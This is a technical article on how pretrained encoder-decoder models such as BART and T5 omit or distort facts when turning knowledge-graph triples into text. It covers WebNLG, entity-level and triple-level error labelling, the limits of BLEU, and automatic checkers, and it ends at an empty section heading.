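# Omissions and distortions when pretrained encoder-decoder models turn knowledge-graph triples into text

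## From knowledge-graph triples to text

In knowledge-graph-to-text generation, a program receives a few facts from a database, such as a person's birthplace and occupation, and produces a short text that expresses them. Around 2020, it became standard to build such programs by taking a language model that already wrote fluent English, usually BART (from Facebook) or T5 (from Google), and training it further on facts paired with texts.

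These models write well, but some of their texts leave a fact out or get it wrong. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2024) gives an example from a BART model. The input held five facts about Nurhan Atasoy and the city of Istanbul. The output changed Atasoy's name to "Guran Ataturk" and omitted Turkey, which the input gave as a place of residence. A reader without the input could not have noticed either error.

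### Triples and knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a property and an object. For example, (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio) means that the astronaut John E Blaha was born in San Antonio. Subjects and objects are entities, which include dates and numbers. The property, which some papers call the predicate, is the relation between them. Triples form a graph because they share entities. San Antonio is the object of this triple, but it can also be the subject of another that gives the city's population. Many knowledge graphs use the Resource Description Framework (RDF) format, so some papers call the task "RDF-to-text".

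One small set of triples can serve as an example throughout. It comes from Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, who took it from DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from the structured parts of Wikipedia:

- (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio)
- (John E Blaha, birthDate, 1942-08-26)
- (John E Blaha, occupation, Fighter pilot)

The human-written text for this set begins "John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 1942-08-26" and ends "worked as a fighter pilot". The writer had to find a phrase for the property "occupation", use "born" once for two triples, and fit all three facts into one sentence. Rule-based systems make these choices with handwritten templates and grammars, while BART and T5 learn to make them from examples.

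### Writing the triples as a string

BART and T5 accept only text, so the triples must first become a single string. This step is called linearisation, and there is no fixed standard for it. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, wrote the subject once and then listed the properties and objects. In that style the example becomes:

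*John E Blaha birthPlace San Antonio, birthDate 1942-08-26, occupation Fighter pilot*

Faille and Gatt's team instead repeated the subject in every triple and put no special separators between the parts.

A set of triples has no natural order, so writing it as a string means choosing one. Three triples can be ordered in six ways, and seven in 5,040. The training data for *ReGen* (2021), a system based on T5, include a few reorderings of each graph to keep the model from memorising one order. The order also affects the output. When Faille and colleagues shuffled the triples of 22,657 graphs, their BART model produced 71,644 distinct texts, or about three per graph.

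### From string to sentence

BART and T5 are encoder-decoder models, which consist of two connected neural networks. The encoder turns the input into numbers, and the decoder uses those numbers to generate text from left to right.

The tokenizer first splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. T5 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a common word may be one token while a rare name such as "Blaha" usually takes several. A model that generates a name piece by piece can start it correctly but get the ending wrong.

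Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. The base version of T5, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), has twelve blocks and uses 768 numbers per token. The main operation in each block is self-attention, which recomputes every token's vector as a weighted average over the sequence. After the last block, the vectors for "San Antonio" can therefore also encode that it is a birthplace, and whose.

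The decoder generates one token at a time. At each step it combines the tokens it has produced so far with information from the input, which it obtains through cross-attention. Cross-attention assigns a weight to every vector in the encoder's final output and takes their weighted average. If all goes well, once the text has reached "born in", most of the weight falls on the vectors for "San Antonio". The decoder then computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, one token joins the text, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole text *y* with *n* tokens, given an input *x*, is the product of these steps:

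P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

A decoding method determines which token is added to the text next. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each one, and retains those with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

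None of these methods compares the text generated so far with the list of triples. Generation stops when the decoder produces an end marker, which can happen before the text has stated every fact.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Both models learned English before they were trained on triples, through pretraining, in which researchers corrupt ordinary text and train the model to restore it. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled its sentences, and trained the model to reproduce the original. They replaced each masked stretch of text with a single placeholder, whatever its length, so the model also had to predict how many words were missing. They trained it on 160 GB of news, books, stories and web pages.

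T5's pretraining is similar, except that the model outputs only the missing pieces. Raffel and colleagues removed 15% of the tokens from text in C4, their collection of about 750 GB of cleaned web pages. In their example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", they removed "for inviting" and "last", and the model has to supply those words.

Restoring text teaches a model which words are plausible in a given context, but not how to read triples. The released T5 models also had some training on translation, summarisation, classification and question answering, but Kale and Rastogi (2020) point out in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* that none of those tasks involved generating text from structured data.

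Fine-tuning fills this gap. It continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each with a linearised set of triples as input and a human-written text as the target. For each token of the target, the model computes a probability given the triples and the correct preceding tokens, and training adjusts the model to reduce the following loss:

Loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the words the human writer chose. The loss has no separate term for covering every triple, so the model learns to cover the input only to the extent that the target texts do.

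Kale and Rastogi fine-tuned T5 in this way for at most 5,000 steps, updating all of its parameters. They asked people whether the outputs conveyed the same information as human-written texts. Pretraining helped most on subject areas that were absent from the fine-tuning data, where the raters accepted 90% of the texts from T5-Large, a version with 770 million parameters, and 66% of those from DualEnc, the best earlier system. On familiar subject areas, they accepted 92% and 89%, respectively.

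Those results date from 2020, and prompting a large language model with a few worked examples now competes seriously with fine-tuning. In *Verbalising Knowledge Graphs into Multiple Languages*, Gardent presents a 2025 comparison across nine languages using Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two families of open-weight models from 2024. With three examples in the prompt, these models beat the fine-tuned systems on unfamiliar kinds of data. They also beat them on familiar data in every language except English.

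### WebNLG and KELM

Most of what researchers know about errors in this task comes from WebNLG, a dataset that pairs DBpedia triples with crowdsourced texts. Each input is a connected set of one to seven triples. For the original 2017 release, Gardent and colleagues had crowdworkers write a sentence for each triple. For larger sets, workers merged these sentences into a natural-sounding text. Five people then answered questions about each merged text, including whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". A text failed if three of the five answered any question negatively, and this check removed 8.7% of the corpus.

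The current version, WebNLG 3.0, comes from a 2020 shared task, a public competition in which teams test their systems on the same data. Its English part, described in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020), has 13,211 training inputs with 35,426 texts, 1,667 development inputs for tuning a system, and 1,779 test inputs. The training inputs belong to 16 categories, such as Astronaut, Airport and Food. For the newly collected texts, the organisers replaced the vote by crowdworkers with a spellchecker, quality checks and manual editing, so some of the human texts may contain errors.

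The test set has three parts:

| Part of the test set | Inputs | Share | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen categories | 490 | 28% | Familiar categories and entities, such as the astronaut Alan Bean |
| Unseen entities | 393 | 22% | Familiar categories but new entities, such as the astronaut Nie Haisheng |
| Unseen categories | 896 | 50% | New categories: Film, Scientist and MusicalWork |

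In addition, 39 of the 220 properties in the test set never occur in the training or development data. The error rate on the whole test set therefore depends heavily on out-of-domain input, meaning input whose entities, categories or source differ from those in the fine-tuning data. The development set contains only categories seen in training, so its error rate does not reflect this.

KELM is a much larger and less reliable collection. Agarwal and colleagues set out to verbalise the whole English part of Wikidata, another knowledge graph linked to Wikipedia. They grouped about 45 million triples into sets of at most five with a common subject. A fine-tuned T5-Large model then wrote a text for each set, producing about 18 million texts that cover about 1,500 properties. A second model scored each text for how well it matched its triples, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 1%.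 Human raters checked only a sample of 200 texts, giving them an average of 4.36 out of 5 for meaning.

A model wrote KELM's texts, so they cannot serve as a standard of correctness, but its triples are still useful. Faille and colleagues used 6,000 of its graphs as a source of unfamiliar entities for models fine-tuned on WebNLG. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) used both KELM and WebNLG to build and test an automatic error detector.

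### Why a missing fact is an error

The WebNLG dataset's curators ask on its Hugging Face page that a model "verbalize all and only the provided input triples". A text that does this correctly is faithful. A text has an omission if it leaves out an input entity or triple, and a distortion if it mentions an entity but gets it partly wrong.

This strictness is possible because the content is selected earlier. Gardent and colleagues used an algorithm to pick coherent sets of triples from DBpedia before crowdworkers wrote the texts. The model therefore doesn't choose which facts to mention, and it should include the dull ones as well as the interesting ones. Checking is also easier than in most writing tasks. The checker compares the text with at most seven triples and needs no outside knowledge. If DBpedia has the wrong birth date, a faithful text repeats it.

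By contrast, a model that summarises a news article has to select its content, so leaving out a fact may be reasonable. Data for such tasks can also be a poor guide to faithfulness. Gardent and colleagues examined 50 random examples from a dataset that pairs Wikipedia infoboxes with text and found none in which the data and the text matched.

### Why BLEU can stay high when a fact is missing

The most common automatic score for generated text is BLEU, which measures word overlap with one or more human-written reference texts. It counts how many of the output's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions (p₁ to p₄) and multiplies it by a penalty (BP) if the output is shorter than the reference:

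BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The penalty is exp(1 − r/c), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output. Nothing in the formula refers to the triples. A dropped date costs a few matching sequences and a small length penalty, and a wrong city costs even less. A correct text with a different word order can lose far more. The example about Blaha shows the effect, with the crowdworker's sentence as the only reference, the date counted as one word and punctuation ignored:

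| Output | Faithful? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| John E Blaha, born in San Diego on 1942-08-26, worked as a fighter pilot. | No, wrong birthplace | 0.78 |
| John E Blaha, born in San Antonio, worked as a fighter pilot. | No, birth date missing | 0.71 |
| John E Blaha was a fighter pilot born in San Antonio on 1942-08-26. | Yes | 0.54 |

Extra references reduce the problem but do not remove it. They give a correct paraphrase more chances to match, and the English test inputs in WebNLG have 2.89 references on average. In the 2020 shared task, Castro Ferreira and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 (1 is perfect agreement) between BLEU and human ratings of how fully each text covered its data. Other automatic scores have similar trouble. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) deliberately damaged good texts, for example by changing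 the director of *Titanic* from Cameron to Kate, and found that automatic scores disagreed with human ones for several kinds of damage.

BLEU can also influence which version of a model people use. During fine-tuning, Kale and Rastogi saved several versions of their model and kept the one with the highest BLEU on the development set. Under that rule, a version that omits a few more facts can still be chosen if its phrasing is closer to the references.

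## Deciding what counts as an omission or a distortion

BLEU doesn't use the triples, so counting errors requires comparing each text with its input. A checker can look for each entity in the text, or decide whether the text expresses the fact in each triple. The same text can look half right by one method and almost entirely wrong by the other.

### Judging entities

Faille and colleagues chose entities for their 2024 corpus of BART outputs. Their annotators gave every input entity one of three labels:

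- Mentioned: the text refers to the entity, in whatever wording.
- Omitted: the text contains neither the entity nor a damaged version of it.
- Distorted: the entity itself is absent, but a damaged version of it is there.

The annotators checked only whether each entity was present in the text. They were told to disregard poor grammar and strange meanings, and to judge each entity "independently of the logic or quality of the text".

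Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, argued for using entities as the unit. Subjects and objects make up two-thirds of the input, and a text that fails to mention one of them cannot be faithful. However, an entity check does not cover the remaining third, the properties, or whether the text connects the right entities with each other.

### Judging triples

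Efimov-Zhang and colleagues use whole triples instead. Their scheme has four labels:

- Correct: the text expresses the triple accurately and completely.
- Incorrect: the text recognisably expresses the triple, but gets one of its three elements wrong or swaps the subject and the object.
- Omitted: the text leaves the triple out, or gets two or more of its elements wrong.
- Extra: the text contains information that matches no input triple.

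A triple counts as omitted, even if the text contains a garbled version of it, when too little of the original fact survives for a reader to trace the sentence back to it. In the paper's example, the input has Paris as the capital of France, but the text has Berlin as the capital of Germany.

The labels lead to two scores:

precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

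Precision is the share of the facts in the text that are correct. Recall is the share of the input facts that appear correctly in the text. An omitted fact lowers only recall, an extra one lowers only precision, and an incorrect one lowers both. F1 combines the two scores as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five triples about Marie Curie. Their example text gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw and leaves out the year of her death. It also adds that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. The other three triples are correct, so precision is 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5, recall is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6, and F1 is 0.55.

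### One output counted both ways

The two counts can differ widely, as they do for the text about Nurhan Atasoy. BART's output begins "Reşadiye born and Istanbul based, Guran Ataturk" and describes this person as winning the "State Award for Superior_Excellence". A second sentence gives the population density of Istanbul.

The input has six distinct entities. The annotators labelled Turkey as omitted, and the names of Atasoy and the award as distorted. The text mentions the other three entities, Istanbul, Reşadiye and the density figure, correctly.

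Efimov-Zhang and colleagues did not label this text. Applying their definitions to it gives the following result:

| Input triple | Problem in the text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Nurhan Atasoy, award, State Award for Superior Achievement) | Wrong subject and wrong object | Omitted |
| (Nurhan Atasoy, residence, Turkey) | Wrong subject, and no mention of Turkey | Omitted |
| (Nurhan Atasoy, birthPlace, Reşadiye) | Wrong subject | Incorrect |
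| (Nurhan Atasoy, residence, Istanbul) | Wrong subject | Incorrect |
| (Istanbul, populationMetroDensity, 2691.0) | None | Correct |

Only one of the five triples is correct, so recall is 0.2. Counting even that one as correct is lenient, because the property refers to the metropolitan area and the text does not.

The counts differ mainly because Atasoy is the subject of four triples. The wrong name is a single distorted entity, but it makes every statement about her wrong. If BART had copied the name correctly and changed nothing else, her birthplace and her residence in Istanbul would also be correct. Recall would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, while the number of correctly mentioned entities would rise only from three to four out of six. An entity count is therefore better for identifying the model's errors, and a triple count is better for measuring how much of the input a reader can learn from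 the text.

The triple scheme is also inconsistent about the award triple. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, it is omitted because two of its elements are wrong, but the discussion of limitations describes triples with one or two wrong elements as incorrect. This choice need not affect the scores. If the triple counts as omitted, the award that "Guran Ataturk" won matches nothing in the input and counts as extra. One omitted triple and one extra triple together add one to each denominator, just as one incorrect triple does. Precision is 0.25 either way, provided that the checker records the extra fact.

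### Kinds of error in real outputs

A plain omission is the easiest error to label. NUIG-DSI, a T5 system from the 2020 WebNLG shared task, received seven triples about the album *Bootleg Series Volume 1: The Quine Tapes*. Its text left out the release date, the running time and one of the two record labels. Each of these entities occurs in only one triple, so there are three omissions whether we count missing entities or missing triples.

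Misspelt names are typical distortions. In the 2024 corpus, BART turned Olga Bondareva into "Olgaondarev", the Doosan Bears into the "Donosan Bears" and the film company Lionsgate into "Lionsburg". Numbers and dates can also be distorted, as when 1997 became 1996, 177539.0 became "1777539" and 11 June 1929 became 5 June. Under the annotators' instructions, a wrong unit of measurement is also a distortion. Wrong numbers are probably more harmful in practice, because they are harder to recognise as mistakes than a misspelling like "Donosan".

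Sometimes a model replaces the right entity with a different one. Faille and colleagues (2021) quote the output "Aaron Turner performs Trance music and played with the band Bobina", generated from an input about another musician, Andrew Rayel. If we count errors by entity, Rayel is missing and Turner is an addition. If we count by triple, the genre and band triples are both incorrect because each has the wrong subject.

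The replacement can also come from elsewhere in the input. CycleGT, another T5 system from 2020, received three triples about a monument in Adams County, Pennsylvania. One was that Cumberland County lies north of Adams County. The output put the monument in Cumberland County. Counted by entity, the only error is the omission of Adams County, since every entity in the text comes from the input. Counted by triple, the location is wrong and the fact about the two counties is missing, so only the year the monument was established is correct.

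Counting entities does not detect some errors. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues give an example from KELM, whose texts come from a T5 model. The triple records that the writer Max Frisch received the Heinrich Heine Prize, but the text reads "He was also nominated for the Heinrich Heine Prize". The text mentions both the person and the prize, and only the property is wrong.

Swapping subject and object has the same effect. The Velvet Underground's album *The Quine Tapes* came after their album *Squeeze*, but Control Prefix, a 2022 system, reversed their order. An annotator who checks only whether the names appear would find both albums and miss the error.

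Faille and colleagues (2021) examined 41 outputs from the 2017 shared task that had received the lowest human rating for meaning, even though an automatic check had found more than 90% of their entities. In 25 of them, every entity was present but the meaning was still wrong, usually because a property was wrong or invented. A text can also have the right properties but attach them to the wrong entities. One output in the same paper gives the photographer Liselotte Grschebina "a total area of 20769100000", which is the area of Israel.

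Additions need a separate search because they don't correspond to any input entity or triple. One text about the cartoon *Bananaman* places the BBC in "the Broadcasting House in London". The input mentions Broadcasting House but not London, so the added detail is an error even though it is true.

Finally, some outputs are degenerate. A text about the film *Super Capers* repeats "the distributor of" five times before giving the distributor's name, Roadside Attractions, as "Roadside Attrón". Degeneracy is best treated as a description of the whole output rather than as another label for a fact. Under the 2024 instructions, an annotator would still check each entity, marking the distributor as distorted and the film's title, which never appears, as omitted.

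### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Research on summarisation and other text generation tasks often uses an older division of errors into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, and extrinsic hallucinations, which cannot be found in it. Reversing two albums is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding London is an extrinsic one. *Data-Based Natural Language Generation* (Faille, 2023) repeats this division from a survey.

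This division is a poor basis for checking knowledge-graph texts, mainly because it describes only what a text contains and so doesn't cover omissions. A text that leaves out half of its input triples and expresses the rest correctly has no hallucinations of either kind.

It is also hard to tell from triples alone whether a text contradicts its input or adds to it. A person has only one date of birth, so a different date contradicts the input. But a person can live in several places and play in several bands. If the input gives Istanbul as a residence and the text gives Ankara, both can be true. Strictly, the text omits one fact and adds another. Likewise, the sentence about Aaron Turner doesn't contradict an input about Andrew Rayel. Labelling such triples as incorrect avoids having to decide whether both statements could be true.

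Faille describes distortions as partial omissions or partial hallucinations, and they are usually both. For example, "Lionsburg" omits the name in the input and adds one that is not there. In the triple scores, an incorrect triple therefore lowers both precision and recall.

### Borderline cases

#### Acceptable variants

Before looking for errors, a checker needs to know how much variation to accept. The 2024 instructions are lenient and allow reformatted dates, missing accents, missing spaces and wrong capitals. A text may leave out the part of a label that only distinguishes it from others, such as "(American band)", and may shorten "Appleton, Wisconsin" to "Appleton". One example accepts "125 m" for 125800 mm (125.8 m), so the instructions also allow some rounding.

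This tolerance makes shortened names hard to judge. One input contained GMA Network Center, the building that houses a Philippine media company. An annotator labelled the name as distorted in a text that placed the company "inside GMA Center". Why dropping "Network" is worse than dropping "Wisconsin" is not obvious, but it may be that "Network" is part of the building's own name, while "Wisconsin" only locates the town.

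Faille and colleagues present this as inconsistent labelling, because another annotator marked the same entity as omitted in a similar text. However, that text mentions the parent company, GMA Network, but no building. Both labels are defensible, so the example is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears.

#### "The same year"

Their other example is a clearer inconsistency. The input gave 1959 as the year in which NASA selected the astronaut Alan Shepard. Two outputs gave 1957 as the year of his degree and then put his selection or hiring in "the same year". One annotator labelled 1959 as mentioned and another as distorted.

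In both texts, "the same year" means 1957, so the date is wrong and labelling it "mentioned" is a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the sentence reads smoothly and does refer to a year. Pronouns can lead to the same mistake, so a checker has to work out what an expression refers to before judging whether it is correct.

#### Wrong numbers

A number can also be so wrong that it is not clearly a version of the original. Faille includes an output that gives San Francisco's area code as 657 instead of 628. "Lionsburg" counts as a distortion because it resembles "Lionsgate", but 657 and 628 share only their first digit. Resemblance is also a bad test for numbers in general. For example, 1996 and 1897 each differ from 1997 by one digit, but one is a year off and the other a century. A more practical test is whether the number fills the same role. By that test, the entity is distorted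 if the text gives a wrong area code for San Francisco and missing if it gives none.

#### Facts that the text implies

The annotators labelled Turkey as omitted from the text about Atasoy, although the text arguably implies residence in Turkey by saying that Atasoy lives in Istanbul. To recover the missing fact, a reader must already know that Istanbul is in Turkey, which the text does not state.

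However, a text need not repeat the wording of a property. In a KELM example from Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, the property was "located in the administrative territorial entity", and the text placed Rosewood "in the Division of Farrer, New South Wales". Their automatic detector reported an error, but the human annotators rejected it. The looser wording still conveys the fact, whereas in the Heinrich Heine Prize example the reader cannot learn from a nomination who won.

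The decision is harder when the text mentions both entities in a triple but never connects them. Another input about *The Quine Tapes* had two record labels, Polydor Records and Universal Music Group, and a location for each. Control Prefix's output named Polydor as the album's label, gave Polydor's location, and then added that Universal is in Santa Monica, without connecting Universal to the album. The text mentions all five entities and contains no false statements.

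The detector labelled the missing connection as incorrect, presumably because the text left out only one element of the triple, the property. Recall is 3/4 under either label, but precision is 3/4 if the triple is labelled incorrect and 1 if it is labelled omitted. "Omitted" seems the better label here because the text makes no false statement that would justify lower precision.

### How well annotators agree

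Three students on an English-taught master's programme in language processing labelled the 2024 corpus in 587 hours of work. Two were native English speakers and the third was highly proficient. Faille and colleagues gave them no formal threshold between an omission and a distortion, so the students used their own judgement.

To measure consistency, the researchers compared the annotators' labels on 100 texts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

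κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two people chose the same label, and pₑ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If chance would produce 60% agreement and two annotators reach 84%, kappa is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. The correction is important for this task because, when most entities are fine, two careless annotators who almost always choose "mentioned" would agree almost all the time.

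The three pairs of annotators had kappa values between 0.56 and 0.69. Faille and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though on a common scale 0.56 is only moderate. The labels are good enough to compare large groups of texts, but a single label on a difficult entity may be wrong. Kappa does not show which labels the annotators confused. If they mostly disagreed about omission versus distortion, a combined count of both would be more reliable than either count alone. Cases like "the same year", where one annotator saw an error and the other did not, would affect the combined count too.

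Annotators still seem to disagree when they judge triples. Three of the researchers behind the triple scheme checked the same 60 detector outputs. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.573 on whether the reported errors were real and 0.646 on which errors the detector had missed. These values come from a different task, so they are not directly comparable with the kappa scores, but they are also well short of full agreement.

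Additions may be the hardest errors to agree on. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also calculated agreement for an older set of crowdsourced labels on restaurant descriptions, and alpha was 0.369 for missing content but only 0.104 for added content. Annotators can check for omissions by working through a list, but to find additions they have to decide where one fact in the text ends and the next begins.

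### A labelling procedure

The following steps combine the two schemes and set a convention where the schemes leave a choice open. They can be applied to a single text using only that text and its triples.

1. List the triples and the distinct entities. Then read the text and work out what every pronoun and every phrase such as "the same year" refers to.
2. Label an entity as mentioned if the text refers to it. Accept synonyms, shorter forms that still identify it, reformatted dates and correctly converted units.
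3. If the entity is not there, look for a damaged version. For a name, this means a recognisable misspelling or a partly wrong form. For a number or date, it means a wrong value in the same role. Label the entity as distorted if you find one and as omitted if you do not.
4. Label a triple as correct if a reader could recover it from the text without outside knowledge. The wording of the property may differ, but its meaning and direction may not.
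5. Label a triple as incorrect if the text states it with one wrong element or with subject and object swapped. Label it as omitted if the text never states it or gets two or more elements wrong.
6. Go through the text again and mark every piece of information that no triple supports, even if it is true. Do not mark the wrong element of an incorrect triple a second time.
7. Calculate precision and recall from the triple labels, and report omitted and distorted entities both separately and together.
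8. Write down each borderline decision and apply it to later texts. Ask a second person to label a sample independently, and calculate kappa before discussing the differences.

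## Detecting the errors automatically

Labelling by hand is slow. Annotators spent 587 hours on 12,886 texts for the 2024 corpus, or almost three minutes per text. To save time, Faille and colleagues gave them only texts that a program had already flagged. Comparing several models, or checking every output of one model, requires such a program.

Some checkers search the text for each input entity. Others test whether the text and the triples imply each other, and some use a language model to label each triple. Unlike BLEU, none of them needs a human-written reference text.

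Precision and recall, which the previous section used to score a text, can also score a checker. A checker's precision is the share of its reported errors that are real, and its recall is the share of real errors that it reports.

### Matching entities

The algorithm that Faille and colleagues published in 2021 looks for at least one mention of every subject and object in the input. It combines four methods:

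1. An entity linker, a program that connects names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, links names to DBpedia. The algorithm keeps only the links that lead to an input entity.
2. Approximate string matching compares short sequences of words in the text with each input entity and its known synonyms. The synonyms come from DBpedia and from handwritten rules for places and quantities.
3. A coreference program works out which name each pronoun refers to. The algorithm assigns any remaining pronoun to the main entity of the graph.
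4. A date parser converts the dates in the text and the input to one format, so that "26 August 1942" matches "1942-08-26".

If two methods find overlapping mentions, the algorithm keeps the one whose spelling is closest to its entity. It then calculates a score for the text:

score = input entities with at least one mention / all input entities

For the text about Nurhan Atasoy, the algorithm found no mention of Atasoy or Turkey, so it scored the text 4/6, or 0.67. The annotators accepted only three of the six entities because they rejected the distorted award name, which the algorithm counted as a mention.

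The award passed because of how string matching works. The algorithm uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Dividing this number by the length of the longer string gives a value between 0 and 1, and the algorithm accepts anything up to 0.4. The following table applies this rule to earlier examples, leaving aside the synonyms and the other three methods:

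| Input entity | Wording in the text | Edits | Distance | Accepted as a mention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doosan Bears | Donosan Bears | 1 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Olga Bondareva | Olgaondarev | 3 | 0.21 | Yes |
| 1997 | 1996 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| State Award for Superior Achievement | State Award for Superior Excellence | 9 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Lionsgate | Lionsburg | 4 | 0.44 | No |
| Nurhan Atasoy | Guran Ataturk | 6 | 0.46 | No |
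| Appleton, Wisconsin | Appleton | 11 | 0.58 | No |

The first four are errors that the rule accepts, and the last is a harmless short form that it rejects. Changing the limit would not solve this, because "Donosan Bears" is closer to its entity's name than "Appleton" is to its own. The synonym list can make the rule accept short forms like "Appleton", but the algorithm cannot distinguish a misspelling from an acceptable variant. Errors in long names are especially likely to be missed, since a whole word can change without reaching the 40% limit.

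Like any entity check, the algorithm ignores properties, so it would accept the sentence about Max Frisch's nomination. The pronoun rule can also hide errors. If a text gives the wrong name for its main subject and then uses "she", the algorithm may count the pronoun as a mention of the right person.

To look for additions, Faille and colleagues checked which names found by the entity linker in the text had DBpedia entries that were not in the input. This method can detect the added name of an unrelated musician, but not an invented property or number.

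#### How accurate the matching is

Faille and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 25,173 human-written WebNLG texts in which other researchers had marked every mention of an entity. Its precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.74 when it had to mark exactly the same words as the annotators, and these rose to 0.83 and 0.82 when small differences were allowed.

The result was worse on BART's outputs. Measured against the manual omission labels in the 2024 corpus, precision was 0.52 and recall was 0.66, so almost half of the reported omissions were false positives.

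The first test counts the mentions the algorithm finds and the second counts the omissions it finds, so this drop does not mean that the algorithm works that much less well on BART's texts. Most entities in a typical text are present, so overlooking even a small share of mentions can produce many false reports of omission.

The second test also counts a reported distortion as a false positive. In the Atasoy text, the algorithm reported two entities, one omitted and one distorted. Its precision for omissions there is therefore 0.5, although both errors are real. Its precision for finding either kind of error is probably higher than 0.52.

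However, recall is probably below 0.66. The annotators saw only texts with at least one undetected entity, so the test could not count omissions in texts that the algorithm had marked as complete.

### Testing whether the text and the triples imply each other

Checking properties requires some understanding of what a sentence means. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) took this understanding from a model trained for another task, natural language inference. Such a model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

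The method uses RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that other researchers had already fine-tuned for this task, without training it on any triples. Because the model takes sentences as input, a template first turns each triple into one. For most properties, the template comes from a human-written WebNLG text about a single triple, with the names removed. If there is no such text, a universal template produces sentences like "The birthPlace of John E Blaha is San Antonio".

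The check then runs in both directions:

1. To find omissions, the generated text is the premise and each triple in turn is the hypothesis. A triple passes if entailment is the most probable of the three outcomes.
2. To find additions, all the triples together are the premise and the whole text is the hypothesis. The text passes if entailment is again the most probable outcome.

Their example has two triples about a restaurant, (Blue Spice, eat_type, pub) and (Blue Spice, area, riverside). The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave these probabilities:

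| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |
| Both triples | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Addition |

The method detects that the text omits the pub and adds the claim about kids. It also gives the text a confidence score equal to the lowest entailment probability, here 0.04.

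The probabilities are less convincing than the result. The model gave "contradiction" the highest probability in the first row, although a restaurant that welcomes children can be a pub. This did not affect the result, because the method treats "contradiction" and "neutral" alike. But that also means it cannot distinguish an omitted triple from one that the text states incorrectly. If a text wrongly gave San Diego as Blaha's birthplace, the entailment check should fail in both directions, and the method would report an omission and an addition instead of one wrong fact.

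The search for additions tests the text as a whole, so it detects that something is unsupported but doesn't identify which words.

#### Accuracy and typical mistakes

Dušek and Kasner tested the method on 2,230 texts from the 2017 WebNLG shared task. Crowdworkers had rated the meaning of each text from 1 to 3, and the researchers counted texts averaging at least 2.5 as correct. The method agreed with this judgement for 77.5% of the texts. Its precision in finding faulty texts was 0.80 and its recall 0.77. Using the universal template for every property lowered agreement to 76.8%.

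They then re-examined 100 of the disagreements. The crowdworkers were right in 51 cases and the method in 42. In the other seven, both were wrong or the answer was unclear. If this sample is typical and the method was right wherever it agreed with the crowdworkers, its real accuracy was about 87%. This estimate is somewhat generous because the method's designers also judged these cases.

Many of the crowd's mistakes were low ratings for clumsy but accurate sentences. The method's mistakes often came from its templates. For the fantasy novel *Aenir*, the template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and the method reported an addition in a correct text that said the book "is written in english". Labels also caused mistakes. One input named "Asterix (comicsCharacter)", and the method reported an omission in a correct text that called him just Asterix.

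The method's accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Dušek and Kasner also used expert labels for E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions with only a handful of properties. The method classified 97.8% of 400 outputs from one generation system correctly, but only 70% of 200 human-written descriptions, which vary far more in wording. BART and T5 learn to imitate human-written texts, so the 97.8% figure may overstate the method's accuracy on their outputs.

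### FactSpotter and Data-QuestEval

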